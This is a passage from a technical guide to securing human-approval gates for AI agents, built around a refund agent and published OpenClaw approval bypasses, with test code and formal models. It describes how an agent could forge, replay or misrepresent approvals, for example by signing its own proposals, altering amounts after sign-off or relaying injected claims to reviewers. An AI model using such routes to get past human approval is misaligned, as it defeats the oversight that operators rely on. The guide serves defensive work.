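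        changed = {**REFUND, field: value}
        assert proposal_digest(changed) != proposal_digest(REFUND), field
```

The first assertion fails if somebody adds a field to the proposal but not to the test. The values in `OTHER` should be close to the real ones, so that the test also catches a digest that covers only part of a field. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* includes a question about whether a payment's authentication code may cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. A digest has the same length however much data goes into it, so leaving out part of the identifier saves no space.

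### Proposals that point to something changeable

The digest covers the text of the proposal, but not what the text refers to. Suppose the proposal reads "pay all refunds in refunds-week-40.csv", and somebody adds a row to the file after the reviewer approves. The proposal and its digest are unchanged, so the executor pays a refund that the reviewer never saw.

The proposal must therefore include a digest of the file's contents as well as its name. The executor has to read the file once, compute the digest from what it has read and pay from that same copy. If it opens the file again after checking it, the contents may have changed in between, as in the file-locking fault in Linux. The same problem arises with other kinds of reference:

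| The proposal refers to | What can change | What to include in the digest |
|---|---|---|
| An email template | The wording | Digest of the finished message |
| A branch of a code repository | The code on that branch | Identifier of the exact commit |
| "All returned orders" | Which orders match | The full list of orders |
| A default currency | The setting | The currency itself |

Sometimes the exact value doesn't exist yet when the person approves. For example, a refund in dollars may depend on the exchange rate at the time of payment. The proposal can then give a maximum, and the executor refuses anything above it. Similarly, when a payment's final amount is unknown, the European Commission requires the authentication code to be specific to the maximum that the customer accepted.

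Its rule for batches is weaker than the shop needs, because it only requires the code for a batch of payments to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Moving €100 from one payee to another changes neither the total nor the list of payees, so a code that met only the rule's minimum would remain valid. A digest of the whole list of refunds would change if any single amount changed.

### Who holds the signing key

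A signature shows that somebody used a particular key, so its value depends on who can use that key. Schrock's draft distinguishes three arrangements.

The draft recommends keeping the signing key inside the approver's phone, laptop or security key. It uses WebAuthn, a web standard that many sites use for signing in without a password. During a normal sign-in, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it. For an approval, the challenge is the digest of the approval record, so the signature is tied to this particular refund. The draft requires user verification, which means a PIN, a password or a biometric check, rather than only user presence, which is usually a touch. An attacker who controls the agent process or even the approval service can't produce this signature without the device and its owner.

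If the approver's software holds the key, for instance in a file or keychain, any program that can read or use the key can approve refunds. In particular, an agent that runs on the approver's own computer with the approver's permissions may be able to sign its own proposals. The draft allows software keys where WebAuthn is impractical, such as on terminals without a screen.

In the remaining arrangement, the operator of the approval service signs for the approver after the approver logs in. Toraman's format works this way, with a record that contains the approver's name but is signed with the gate's key. Toraman acknowledges that the signature shows that the gate issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but does not show who physically approved. Schrock's draft tells others to treat such a record as the operator's own claim, and advises against this arrangement in new systems.

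The operator's key may still be enough for the refund agent. The shop already trusts its approval service, and the agent process can't use the service's key, so it can't forge an approval. But the shop gives up protection against its own administrators and against anyone who breaks into the service. Many shops would accept that risk for €240 refunds, but a bank that releases million-euro transfers probably should not.

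With device keys, the executor needs a directory that lists which key belongs to which approver. If the operator controls this directory, it can add a key of its own under Alice's name and sign as Alice. The draft therefore requires the customer's organisation to sign the directory, or a second party to confirm each new entry. Without either, executors should treat every approval as the operator's own claim, though the draft says its reference software doesn't yet do this. Even a well-run directory only links a key to an account, so the organisation must also make sure that the account belongs to the right person.

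The refusal test for the payment credential also works for signing keys. The tester works from the agent's environment, signs a separate approval with each key that the agent's account can use, and checks that the executor rejects every approval.

### Signed records and protected database rows

An ordinary database row can hold all the fields of an approval record, but anyone with permission to write to the table can create or change an approval. If the record is signed, the executor can detect forgery or alteration wherever the record is stored, including in the agent's own shared state. A signature doesn't stop someone from deleting the record or presenting it twice.

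The shop can manage without signatures if the executor reads approvals directly from a table that the agent process can't write to:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON approvals TO approval_service;
GRANT SELECT ON approvals TO executor;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON used_approvals TO executor;
```

The approval service can add rows but can't change or delete them. The executor records each use in a separate table, so it never needs to edit an approval. To test this, the tester logs in to the database with the agent's account, tries to insert, change and delete an approval, and checks that the database refuses each attempt. The approval service must also accept decisions only from logged-in staff, or the agent could ask it to insert a row.

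This works for a single organisation that trusts its database administrators. The record needs a signature when it passes through the agent process, when the executor belongs to another company, or when an auditor needs evidence that the administrators couldn't have written themselves.

A message authentication code can replace a signature and takes less computation. The approval service and the executor both compute it with the same secret key, and the agent can't forge an approval without that key. But the executor could also forge one, since it has the key, so an auditor can't tell from the code which of the two created the record. Schrock's draft doesn't allow shared keys for anything that an outside party has to verify.

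Having complete fields in an approval record matters more than signing it. A signed record that contains only "approved = true" is evidence that somebody approved something, but it doesn't identify which refund, so an attacker can attach it to any refund. An unsigned row with the right proposal digest at least limits the approval to one refund.

### What the approver saw

The approver reads a screen, but their key signs a digest, so the signature stays valid even if the screen shows the wrong amount. Schrock calls this the most serious risk in the protocol.

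The most important defence is for the review page to read the amount, payee and order from the proposal data that goes into the digest, never from a summary that the model wrote. A tester can check this by giving the page a proposal for €240.00 with a summary that mentions €24.00, and confirming that the page shows €240.00 as the amount to approve. Long values also need a test, because a page that cuts off the payee's identifier may make two different accounts look the same.

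The agent's explanation can still help the reviewer, but a customer's message may have influenced it, for example by leading the agent to write that finance has already agreed. The draft limits the explanation to 280 characters of plain text without links, and requires the page to label it as an unverified claim and show it separately from the proposal. The draft also forbids using the explanation to relax the approval rules.

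The record can include a digest of what the page displayed, which the approver signs along with the rest of the record. In one of the draft's methods, the verifier recreates the display from the proposal using fixed rules and compares the digests. It also checks the review software's signature, using a key it already trusts. Without the signature check, a dishonest page could show a false amount, such as €24.00, and report the digest of the correct display.

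Even a matching digest doesn't prove what the approver saw on the screen. Malicious software on the approver's computer could display a different amount over the real one. For the most valuable actions, the draft requires a second display that the operator of the approval service doesn't control. For example, the executor might send the amount and payee to the approver's phone. Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard that Gervais describes, has the browser, rather than the merchant's page, show the payment details. The party relying on the confirmation then checks that the signed details match the payment it expects. The specification considers the case of a merchant that gives the bank one amount and the browser another.

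None of these measures shows that the person read or understood the proposal, since a careless click produces the same record as a careful one. The draft recommends tracking how quickly people sign and how often they refuse, since approvals within a second or two suggest that nobody is reading. It also recommends drills, with the reviewers' consent, in which the screen and the proposal disagree. Tsipursky proposes a similar exercise, in which an agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes one of its terms. Such exercises measure how attentive reviewers are in general, but can't show whether the person who approved this refund noticed the amount.

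## How the executor checks the approval before acting

An approval record protects the shop only if the executor compares it with the refund it is about to pay. This executor makes no such comparison:

```python
def pay(state):
    if state["approved"]:
        provider.refund(state["order"], state["amount"])
```

The executor reads both the decision and the amount from shared state, so the agent process can change either. *Right to History* (2026), which compares four approval mechanisms, lists the one in OpenAI's development kit as a Boolean flag, a value that is either true or false. Such a flag is safe only if the agent can't set it and it applies to a single fixed proposal.

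A safer executor loads the approval record from a table that the agent process can't write:

```python
def execute(record_id, proposal_text):
    proposal = parse_strictly(proposal_text)                  # 1. freeze
    record = approvals.load(record_id)
    require(record.action_hash == proposal_digest(proposal))  # 2. digest
    require(signature_is_valid(record))                       # 3. signature
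    require(may_approve(record.approver, proposal))           #    and approver
    require(record.audience == MY_ADDRESS)                    # 4. target,
    require(record.policy_hash == current_policy_hash())      #    policy
    require(clock() < record.expires_at)                      #    and expiry
    require(consume(record_id))                               # 5. consume
    provider.refund(proposal)                                 # 6. execute
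```

`require` stops the function if its condition is false. The agent process still supplies both arguments, but the digest check fails if the process alters the proposal or supplies the record of another refund.

In step 1, the executor makes a private copy of the proposal, and every later step uses that copy. In step 2, it computes the digest itself, because if it accepted one that arrived with the proposal, the agent could send the old digest with a new amount. In step 3, the public key must come from the shop's own directory of approvers, since a forger could put any key in the record. In step 4, the executor uses its own address, rules and clock.

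Steps 2 to 4 change nothing, so their order among themselves doesn't affect safety as long as all of them pass before step 5. Other changes of order cause faults:

| Changed order | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Compute the digest from shared state, then copy the proposal | The agent changes the amount in between, and the executor pays an amount nobody approved |
| Consume the record before checking it | A request with a wrong amount uses up the approval, and the correct refund then fails |
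| Pay before consuming the record | A second worker, or a restart after a crash, pays again |
| Check the expiry, then wait for a slow service | The approval expires during the wait, and the refund goes out anyway |

To prevent the last fault, the executor can check the expiry again as part of the step that consumes the record.

### The order in Schrock's draft

Schrock's draft lists eleven steps for checking an approval before an action, and most match the shop's. Some of the others protect approvals that need several people. The verifier compares the attempt's random number with the registered one. It also checks that the listed approvers are the ones the current policy selects, so two valid signatures aren't enough if the agent chose which two employees to ask.

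The last step evaluates the current policy again and compares its digest with the one the approvers signed, so a rule change stops any refund that is still waiting. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead fix the policy version when the transaction starts and check the decision against that version. This makes the decision easy to reconstruct later, but it is less safe for payments because lowering the shop's limit halfway through would not stop the refund.

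The facts behind a decision can change as well. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice whose vendor is blocklisted after someone approves payment. The proposal hasn't changed, so its digest still matches. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a revision of the task's state, and a newer revision invalidates the approval. The shop could do the same by putting the order's version number in the proposal. Then, if a customer recovers the €240.00 through their card company and the shop updates the order, the executor refuses the refund even if the approval hasn't expired.

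### Satisfied, refused or undetermined

Schrock's verifier returns exactly one of three results. The shop's executor needs the same three:

| What the executor finds | Outcome | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Every check passes | Satisfied | Consumes the record and pays |
| The amount differs, the approval has expired, or the approver lacked authority | Refused | Stops until there is a new approval |
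| The approval database or the policy service doesn't answer | Undetermined | Pays nothing and repeats the checks later |

If the executor can't complete a check, it must not make the payment, because the check might have failed. While the policy service is down, for example, the executor can't confirm that the shift lead's limit still covers €240.00. Paying anyway would also help attackers, since overloading a service is often easier than forging a signature.

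Keeping this outcome separate from a refusal is still useful. After a brief outage, the approval record is unused and still valid, so the executor can try again without asking the reviewer again. The two outcomes also need different alerts, because many undetermined checks suggest an outage, while many refusals suggest a bug or an attack.

Code that distinguishes only true from false tends to lose the third outcome. For example, a function may return `None` when a service times out, and a caller that tests `if result is not False` then pays. A test can switch off each service in turn:

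```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("service", ["approvals", "directory", "policy"])
def test_outage_never_pays(shop, service):
    record = shop.approve(REFUND)
    with shop.outage(service):
        assert shop.execute(record, REFUND) == "undetermined"
        assert shop.provider.calls == []
    assert shop.execute(record, REFUND) == "paid"
```

The last line confirms that only the outage prevented the payment and that it didn't use up the approval.

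Schrock's draft also requires anyone who claims to implement it to publish and pass a set of hostile test cases. Many present a genuine approval where it doesn't apply, such as for a different action, to a different system, or under a policy that has since changed. Another combines signatures from two separate attempts. In one case, the policy needs two of three possible approvers, and the verifier must accept exactly two signatures. Without this case, a verifier that wrongly required all three would pass the whole set. The draft's own verifier has 27 generated cases, but they come from the same repository as the verifier, so they aren't independent evidence that it is correct.

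### Two workers and one approval

Suppose the queue that feeds the executor delivers a refund twice, and two workers pick it up at the same moment. An executor might consume the record like this:

```python
    require(record.used_at is None)
    approvals.mark_used(record_id)
```

Both workers load the record while it is unused, so both pass the check on the first line. Each then marks the record as used and pays €240.00, so the customer receives €480.00. The executor does check that the record is unused, but the second worker can read the field before the first one writes to it.

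A single conditional update closes the gap:

```sql
UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = :record_id AND used_at IS NULL AND expires_at > now();
```

The executor pays only if this command changes exactly one row. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, when two updates target the same row, the second waits for the first to finish, then tests its `WHERE` clause again on the changed row. Here `used_at` is no longer empty, so the second update changes no rows. A two-session example on pgsql-bugs, PostgreSQL's mailing list for bug reports, shows the server returning "UPDATE 0" in this case.

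The executor needs a new permission to make this update, and the shop can limit it to one column with `GRANT UPDATE (used_at) ON approvals TO executor`. The executor can instead add a row to a separate table of used approvals. This gives the same protection if the table's primary key is the approval record's identifier, because the database then rejects a second row for the same approval.

The database has to commit the update before the executor calls the provider. If the payment happens inside the open transaction, a crash after the payment undoes the update and leaves the record looking unused.

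Two workers rarely collide by chance, so the test has to force them to:

```python
def test_two_workers_pay_once(shop):
    record = shop.approve(REFUND)
    shop.before_consume = threading.Barrier(2).wait
    with ThreadPoolExecutor(2) as pool:
        results = list(pool.map(lambda _: shop.execute(record, REFUND), range(2)))
    assert sorted(results) == ["paid", "refused"]
    assert shop.provider.total_paid == Decimal("240.00")
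```

After passing every check, each worker waits at the barrier until the other has done the same, and only then marks the record as used. The executor with a gap between checking the record and marking it therefore fails this test every time.

### A second record for the same decision

Consuming each record once doesn't prevent a duplicate refund if the approval service issues another record for the same click. Suppose the refund succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent proposes the refund again. The approval service finds the reviewer's earlier approval and issues a new, unused record. The executor accepts this record and pays the refund again.

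Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. To measure how often agents create the opportunity for it, they gave three families of language models 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain result and three random seeds, for 10,152 runs. The models requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. These runs included deliberate failures, so the rates don't show how often agents repeat requests in ordinary use.

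The fix is to count uses of the decision instead of the record. The approval service gives each click a unique identifier and allows only one record for each combination of click and proposal digest. A repeated request then returns the existing record, which the executor has already used. If a customer returns two identical lamps, the reviewer clicks twice and both refunds can go out.

The system by Xu and colleagues blocked every repeat of this kind in tests on 282 workflows, while four published systems issued a new permission each time. A plain server-side ledger with the same rules did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored state rather than the token's format.

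Equivalent requests must produce the same digest, or the same proposal written differently would count as a new action. With rules written for each tool, 0.9% of equivalent pairs received different digests, compared with 13.9% without them. If equivalent refund requests in the shop receive different digests, the reviewer should at least see a warning that the order already has a refund.

### Crashes and idempotency keys

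The executor can crash at any point, and the order of consuming and paying determines the damage:

| When the executor crashes | Consume, then pay | Pay, then consume |
|---|---|---|
| Before both steps | Record unused, nothing paid. Trying again is safe. | The same |
| Between the steps | Record used, nothing paid. The customer waits. | Record unused, €240.00 paid. Trying again pays twice. |
| After both steps, before saving the result | Record used, €240.00 paid | Record used, €240.00 paid |

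Consuming the approval first is safer, but after a restart the executor may find a used record with no saved result. It then can't determine whether it crashed before or after the payment. A lost reply from the provider causes the same uncertainty without a crash. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, notes that its one-use rule limits how often an executor uses a token, but not how often the outside effect happens.

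An idempotency key resolves this if the provider supports it. The key is an identifier that the executor sends with the payment request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the result of the first request instead of paying again. The key must be the same on every attempt, so the executor should derive it from the approval record. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the record's hash.

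Xu and colleagues give each permitted use three states, called issued, prepared and committed. In the shop, these correspond to a record that is unused, used without a result, and used with a result. The executor saves the frozen proposal and the key when it consumes the record. After a restart, it looks for used records without a result and resends each request with the same key. The provider treats both requests as one payment, so the approval is still used only once.

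Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure, and no action took effect twice. When they replaced the receiving service with one that ignored the keys, duplicates appeared. The three-state procedure took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is too short a delay to justify leaving it out.

Stripe, a payment provider, may remove an idempotency key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with the same key as new. An executor that restarts after a long weekend and retries a refund could therefore pay it twice. The executor has to stop retrying well before the key can be removed, and after that a person or program should look for the refund in the provider's records. Stripe also returns an error if a key is reused with different parameters, which would expose an executor that failed to save its frozen copy.

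The team has to decide whether recovery may finish a payment after the approval has expired. The executor consumed the approval record in time, but if the original request never reached the provider, recovery sends the money late. Looking up the refund before resending the request avoids most of these cases.

Without idempotency keys, the executor risks either a missing payment or a double one. *PACE* saves a note before each call and repeats a call after a crash only if it can prove that the call was never sent. EffectMatch marks an unknown result as indeterminate, blocks the steps that depend on it, and requires a new approval for another attempt. With either rule, some customers wait until somebody checks the provider's records, but no customer receives €480.00 because the executor acted on an unknown result.

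### When the action has additional effects

Executing the frozen copy guarantees what the executor requests, but the receiving system may do more. In the invoice example by Zhang and colleagues, somebody approves changing an invoice's status to "paid". That change activates a database trigger, which is code that runs automatically after a change, and the trigger inserts a notification that nobody approved.

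For a database, the executor can inspect the result before making it permanent. EffectMatch runs the command in an open transaction, collects all changes in the tables it monitors, and compares them with the approved changes. If they differ, it rolls the transaction back. In tests on three database tasks with hidden triggers, a checker that examined only the submitted command accepted all 27 faulty runs. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and completed every correct run.

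This protection requires a complete list of approved changes, which takes effort to write for each kind of action. It also requires a system that can hold a change back. Payment providers usually can't do this, so the executor can only check a refund after it is issued and raise an alarm if it differs from the approved one.

### Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the executor's check with a check of the route that the run took. A component called the transaction manager fixes the policy version and the visible part of an append-only ledger at the start of a transaction. The ledger stores the decision together with the evidence the reviewer saw. Before it acts, the executor, which they call the commit adapter, requires four conditions to hold:

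1. **Route.** The steps that the run took must form a path in the validated workflow graph and include a gate of the right type for that path. The list of steps comes from the runtime or from signed events, never from the model.
2. **Policy and ledger.** The decision must belong to the policy version and the part of the ledger that the transaction manager fixed.
3. **Artifact.** The digest of the thing the executor is about to use must match the one in the decision. If the reviewer edited it, the record contains digests of the original, the edit and the result, and the executor may use only the result.
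4. **Reuse and automation.** A past decision may count again only if the circumstances and policy match and the earlier reviewer's authority still suffices. The system must write a new record that points back to the original decision. An automatic rule may replace the reviewer only if the policy permits it and the rule's own checks pass.

Because of the last condition, an action can meet all four without anyone having looked at it. A shop that promises human approval for every refund must turn off both reuse and automatic rules for refunds.

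The design trusts the transaction manager, the graph validator, the executor and the ledger-writing service. An attacker who controls any one of them can defeat the guarantee. The design also assumes credential confinement. It handles only one decision-maker per gate, so approval by two people would need an extension.

In the first of the evaluation's two main parts, the validator checked 999 artificial graphs based on 333 branching layouts. Some were correct, and the others had a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type, or a gate that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every correct graph and rejected every faulty one. The researchers generated the graphs and the faults themselves, so the result mainly shows that the program implements its algorithm correctly.

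The second part rebuilt approval records from 271,035 recorded cases, made up of 33,056 code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub, 236,532 machine translations that people had edited for Wikipedia, and 1,447 cases from a study of writing suggestions. In 252,386 cases the data included the approved text or code, and the recomputed digest matched the recorded one every time. The remaining cases were translations whose final text was missing. The matches show that the system can store and reproduce what a digest covers, but nobody tried to replace an approved item with another, so it remains untested whether an executor would refuse an item with a different digest.

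The same data shows that reusing decisions is risky. Accepting a past decision whenever the circumstances matched exactly would have avoided 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but in about 38% of those avoided reviews, the reused decision differed from the one the person made. A rule that let short, low-risk translations through without review did worse, with disagreement in roughly 63% of the additional cases it covered. People often polish an acceptable translation, so disagreement doesn't prove that the rule was wrong, but it does show that the rule can't replace the person's decision.

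Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their design with an approval system in real use or test the executor's security. None of the recorded cases contained proof of the reviewer's authority, so the researchers generated artificial credentials, and their check rejected all the invalid ones. The four conditions are a useful specification for someone building a refund gate, but the evaluation doesn't replace tests of the shop's own executor.

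### Random sequences of operations

Each test so far covers a failure that somebody thought of. A test that performs the shop's operations in random order can find others:

```python
OPERATIONS = ["propose", "edit", "approve", "expire", "execute", "retry"]

def test_every_payment_has_its_own_approval():
    payments = 0
    for seed in range(5000):
        rng, shop = random.Random(seed), TestShop()
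        for _ in range(30):
            shop.run(rng.choice(OPERATIONS), rng)
        unspent = []
        for event in shop.events:
            if event.kind == "approved":
                unspent.append(event)
            elif event.kind == "paid":
                match = next((a for a in unspent if a.refund == event.refund
                              and event.time < a.expires_at), None)
                assert match, (seed, shop.events)
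                unspent.remove(match)
                payments += 1
    assert payments > 1000
```

`TestShop` runs the real approval service and executor with an artificial clock and a stand-in for the payment provider. "Edit" changes the amount in shared state, "expire" moves the clock past the approval's expiry time, and "retry" repeats the last request as if its reply had been lost. The stand-in logs a payment only when money would have moved, so a retry that returns an earlier result isn't logged.

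The invariant, the rule that must hold after every sequence, is that each payment has its own matching earlier approval. The test compares the order, amount and payee that the reviewer saw with those that the provider received. It doesn't use the shop's digest function, so it also detects a faulty digest that treats "240.00" and "24000" as equal. The final assertion detects an executor that satisfies the invariant by refusing everything.

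*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses almost the same rule for recorded tool calls. Its verifier requires the user's approval to come before the call and to cover the exact session, action, tool and inputs. An approval to email Alice doesn't cover a different recipient or a changed message.

Short sequences are enough to find the main bugs. The executor that reads a flag fails on propose, approve, edit, execute. An executor that never consumes its records fails on propose, approve, execute, execute. If each of the six operations has fixed parameters, there are only 6^6 = 46,656 sequences of length six, and a fast test can run them all. For longer sequences, a library such as Hypothesis generates random ones and shortens any that fail, so the developer has fewer steps to read.

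This test runs one operation at a time, so it can't find the race between two workers. To cover that, the tester can split "execute" into check, consume and pay, and use the random sequence to pick which worker takes the next step. Adding a "crash" operation that stops a worker between steps also tests the recovery code.

### A formal model of the same rules

A formal model describes the rules without the program's other details, so that a tool can check every possible order of steps. TLA+ is a language for such models. The model below has one approval and two workers, and the amount can change at any time:

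```tla
---- MODULE Refund ----
EXTENDS Naturals, Sequences
VARIABLES amount, signed, used, copy, step, paid
Workers == {"A", "B"}

Init == /\ amount = 240 /\ signed = 0 /\ used = FALSE /\ paid = <<>>
        /\ copy = [w \in Workers |-> 0]
        /\ step = [w \in Workers |-> "check"]

Edit == /\ amount' \in {240, 2400}
        /\ UNCHANGED <<signed, used, copy, step, paid>>
Approve == /\ signed = 0 /\ signed' = amount
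           /\ UNCHANGED <<amount, used, copy, step, paid>>
Check(w) == /\ step[w] = "check" /\ signed = amount
            /\ copy' = [copy EXCEPT ![w] = amount]
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "consume"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<amount, signed, used, paid>>
Consume(w) == /\ step[w] = "consume" /\ ~used /\ used' = TRUE
              /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "pay"]
              /\ UNCHANGED <<amount, signed, copy, paid>>
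Pay(w) == /\ step[w] = "pay" /\ paid' = Append(paid, copy[w])
          /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "done"]
          /\ UNCHANGED <<amount, signed, used, copy>>

Next == Edit \/ Approve \/ \E w \in Workers : Check(w) \/ Consume(w) \/ Pay(w)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<amount, signed, used, copy, step, paid>>
PaidAsApproved == paid \in {<<>>, <<signed>>}
====
```

A name with a prime, such as `amount'`, stands for the value after the step. `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `~` means "not". The invariant, `PaidAsApproved`, permits either no payment or a single payment of the approved amount.

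The model has only 50 reachable states, so a checker can visit all of them. If `~used` moves from `Consume` to `Check`, both workers can pass the check before either consumes the approval, and the shortest failure takes seven steps and includes two payments of €240. If `Pay` uses `amount` instead of `copy[w]`, the sequence approve, check, consume, edit, pay leads to a payment of €2,400. As with seeded faults in a graph test, it's worth making each of these one-line changes to confirm that the checker reports the failure.

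Schrock's draft contains a larger state machine for approvals. An attempt starts as requested, may be partly approved for a time, then becomes approved and finally committed. It can also end as denied or expired. The draft names five invariants:

| Invariant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ConsumeOnce | An attempt reaches a final state at most once within one shared store |
| BindingMatch | A signature counts only for the proposal it covers |
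| TerminalIrreversibility | A committed, denied or expired attempt never reopens |
| SelfApprovalImpossible | The initiator is never an approver, and no approver counts twice |
| NoBypassWrite | An attempt becomes committed only by going through the full sequence |

The first invariant applies only "within one shared store". If the shop runs executors in two regions, each with its own database, both can accept the same record and the customer receives €480.00 a second time. To prevent this, both executors must consume records in the same database, or each record must name the one region that may use it.

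EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the draft, reports that its TLA+ model declares 26 theorems and that a second model, written in Alloy, declares 35 facts and 15 assertions. It checks both models whenever its developers change the code. In Alloy, a fact is an assumption that the tool takes as true and an assertion is a claim that it checks, so the 35 facts aren't results. If a modeller writes "no approver is the initiator" as a fact, the tool will confirm that self-approval is impossible even if the protocol allows it, so anyone judging such a model should read its assumptions before its results.

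The draft also describes a third model, in the security-protocol tool Tamarin, that avoids this mistake for single use. The model derives single use from the step that consumes the approval instead of assuming it. When the developers built a version without that step, Tamarin found an attack that uses the same approval twice.

Schrock lists many things these models leave out. They prove nothing about how AI models behave or about an attacker who has taken over the machine. They treat signatures as perfect and don't check the code that reads the data, the arithmetic on amounts or the accuracy of clocks. They don't show that a payment happens exactly once at the provider. The shop's small model has most of the same gaps, and it also omits expiry, crashes and the approver's identity.

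A correct model also doesn't make the program correct. A developer can write `~used` in the right place in TLA+ and still leave the gap between reading and writing in the Python code. *Smart Casual Verification of CCF’s* (2024) describes how the developers of CCF, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, used automated tests to connect their TLA+ specification to their C++ code. The shop can do this on a small scale by recording the steps of its random sequences and checking that the model allows each one. If the executor takes a step that the model doesn't allow, either the code has a bug or the model is wrong about how the system works.

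## Approval bugs in released software and the tests that catch them

Programmers who fix a bug usually add a regression test, which fails on the old version and passes on the new one. A team building an approval gate can write such tests for bugs that other projects have published, before it finds any of its own.

Most of these tests obtain a valid approval, change one thing, and check that the executor refuses. They then check that the unchanged request still runs.

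### OpenClaw's command approvals

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email, can run commands on its owner's computers. A central program called the gateway receives each request and can send the command to another machine, called a node. The owner can require a person to approve these commands. In March 2026, public databases of security bugs listed five ways in which this approval could fail:

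| Fault | Affected versions | Fixed in | Published | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway accepted approval fields from the caller | Before 2026.2.14 | 2026.2.14 | 5 March | No overall rating |
| Approval not tied to one machine | Up to 2026.2.22-2 | 2026.2.23 | 2 March | Medium (6.9 out of 10) |
| Environment not covered | Up to 2026.2.25 | 2026.2.26 | 2 March | Medium in the text, low in the database |
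| Script files not covered | Before 2026.3.11 | 2026.3.11 | 13 March | High |
| Displayed text differed from the command | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 | 13 March | High |

The first fault let a command run without any approval. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* (2026), a record from a security company, reports that the gateway didn't remove internal approval fields from the parameters that logged-in callers sent. The record gives no overall rating, but it marks the possible damage as high in all six categories of the standard scoring system. The test sends an unapproved request with every internal approval field filled in, and passes only if the gateway refuses it. Rejecting every field that the public interface doesn't define is safer than removing the known internal ones, because a developer may later add another internal field and forget to make the gateway remove it.

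The approval also didn't specify which machine it was for. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), the corrected version stores the machine's node identifier with each approval request and refuses to run the command on any other machine. The test approves a command for one machine, presents the approval on a second, and checks that the second rejects it. Both machines must belong to the same gateway, as they did in the reported fault, or the second might reject the approval for an unrelated reason.

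Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts and that can change what it does. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026) describes approvals that didn't always cover them. According to the advisory, most default single-operator setups don't rely on this kind of approval. A test for this bug changes one variable between approval and execution.

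The fourth fault resembles the proposal that names a file of refunds without fixing the file's contents. A further entry, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) of 13 March, explains that when a command ran a script, OpenClaw recorded the script's contents only if the program running it was on a built-in list. For other programs, it skipped the final check before execution. The corrected version runs such a command on an approval only if it can tie the approval to exactly one file. To test for this fault, the tester approves a script, edits it and checks that the product refuses to run it. The tester should repeat this with every script-running program that the product supports and with one that is missing from the list, since only the missing program would have exposed the fault in OpenClaw.

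OpenClaw's approval screen could show a simplified form of a command while OpenClaw ran the full form, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026). Approvals now cover the exact list of arguments, and the simplified text appears only as a secondary preview. A test that changes a field between approval and execution doesn't reveal this fault, because the fault occurs even when nothing changes. The test has to compare the text on the screen with the command that runs.

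### Changing one field at a time

A single test can cover the arguments, machine and environment, along with the working directory and the session:

```python
REQUEST = {"argv": ["report", "--week", "40"], "cwd": "/srv/shop",
           "env": {"LANG": "en"}, "node": "office-1", "session": "s-1"}
OTHER = {"argv": ["report", "--week", "41"], "cwd": "/srv/test",
         "env": {"LANG": "de"}, "node": "office-2", "session": "s-2"}

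def test_no_field_is_missing():
    assert OTHER.keys() == REQUEST.keys() == fields_used_by_executor()

@pytest.mark.parametrize("field", OTHER)
def test_one_changed_field_is_refused(runner, field):
    approval = runner.approve(REQUEST)
    changed = {**REQUEST, field: OTHER[field]}
    assert runner.execute(approval, changed) == "refused"
    assert runner.started == []
    assert runner.execute(approval, REQUEST) == "ran"
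```

Here `runner` is the real approval and execution code, with a stand-in that records commands instead of running them. The refund digest test also changed every field, but it called only the digest function. This test goes through the executor because an executor can have a correct digest function and still fail to call it on some routes.

The first test matters as much as the second because a developer who forgets to include the environment in the approval will probably forget it in the test data too. `fields_used_by_executor` therefore has to read the field names from the executor's own code, for instance from the type of the object it accepts.

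The tester should change a field with several entries in more than one way. For the environment, this means adding a variable, removing one and altering one, because a comparison that checks only the approved variables would miss an added one.

### The versioned binding

OpenClaw's fix for the environment fault replaced the whole method of matching an approval to a command. The new method uses a record, `systemRunBindingV1`, which covers the exact arguments, the working directory, the agent and session, and a digest of the environment. The gateway can't request an approval without the list of arguments, and the executor doesn't run the command if the binding is missing or doesn't match.

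The executor can use the version number in the name to determine which fields an approval record must contain. Without it, if an older program stored an approval with no environment digest, the executor can't determine whether the approved command had no special environment or the program didn't record the environment. A lenient comparison treats both as a match. A developer who adds a field can call the new format V2 and stop accepting V1.

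This works only if the older matching method, which didn't use version numbers, is removed. OpenClaw's developers removed it because, if it had remained as a fallback, the protection would have been only as strong as the older rule. The removal is a minor inconvenience for users, who may have to repeat approvals that were pending during the upgrade.

A regression suite should check that the executor refuses an approval without a binding, one with an older version and one with a version number that doesn't exist yet. OpenClaw's developers added tests of this kind, for mismatched bindings, as part of the fix, according to the advisory.

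### Comparing the approved command with the one that runs

Environment variables still caused problems after the versioned binding was introduced. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run env override filtering allowed dangerous helper-command pivots* describes a filter that let through variables able to redirect an approved tool, which version 2026.3.7 corrected. The binding also missed some variables that reached the program, because the approval code and the execution code standardised variable names differently. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) of 7 April rates this fault medium severity (6.9) and lists versions up to 2026.4.1 as affected. Version 2026.4.2 makes both sides use the same rules.

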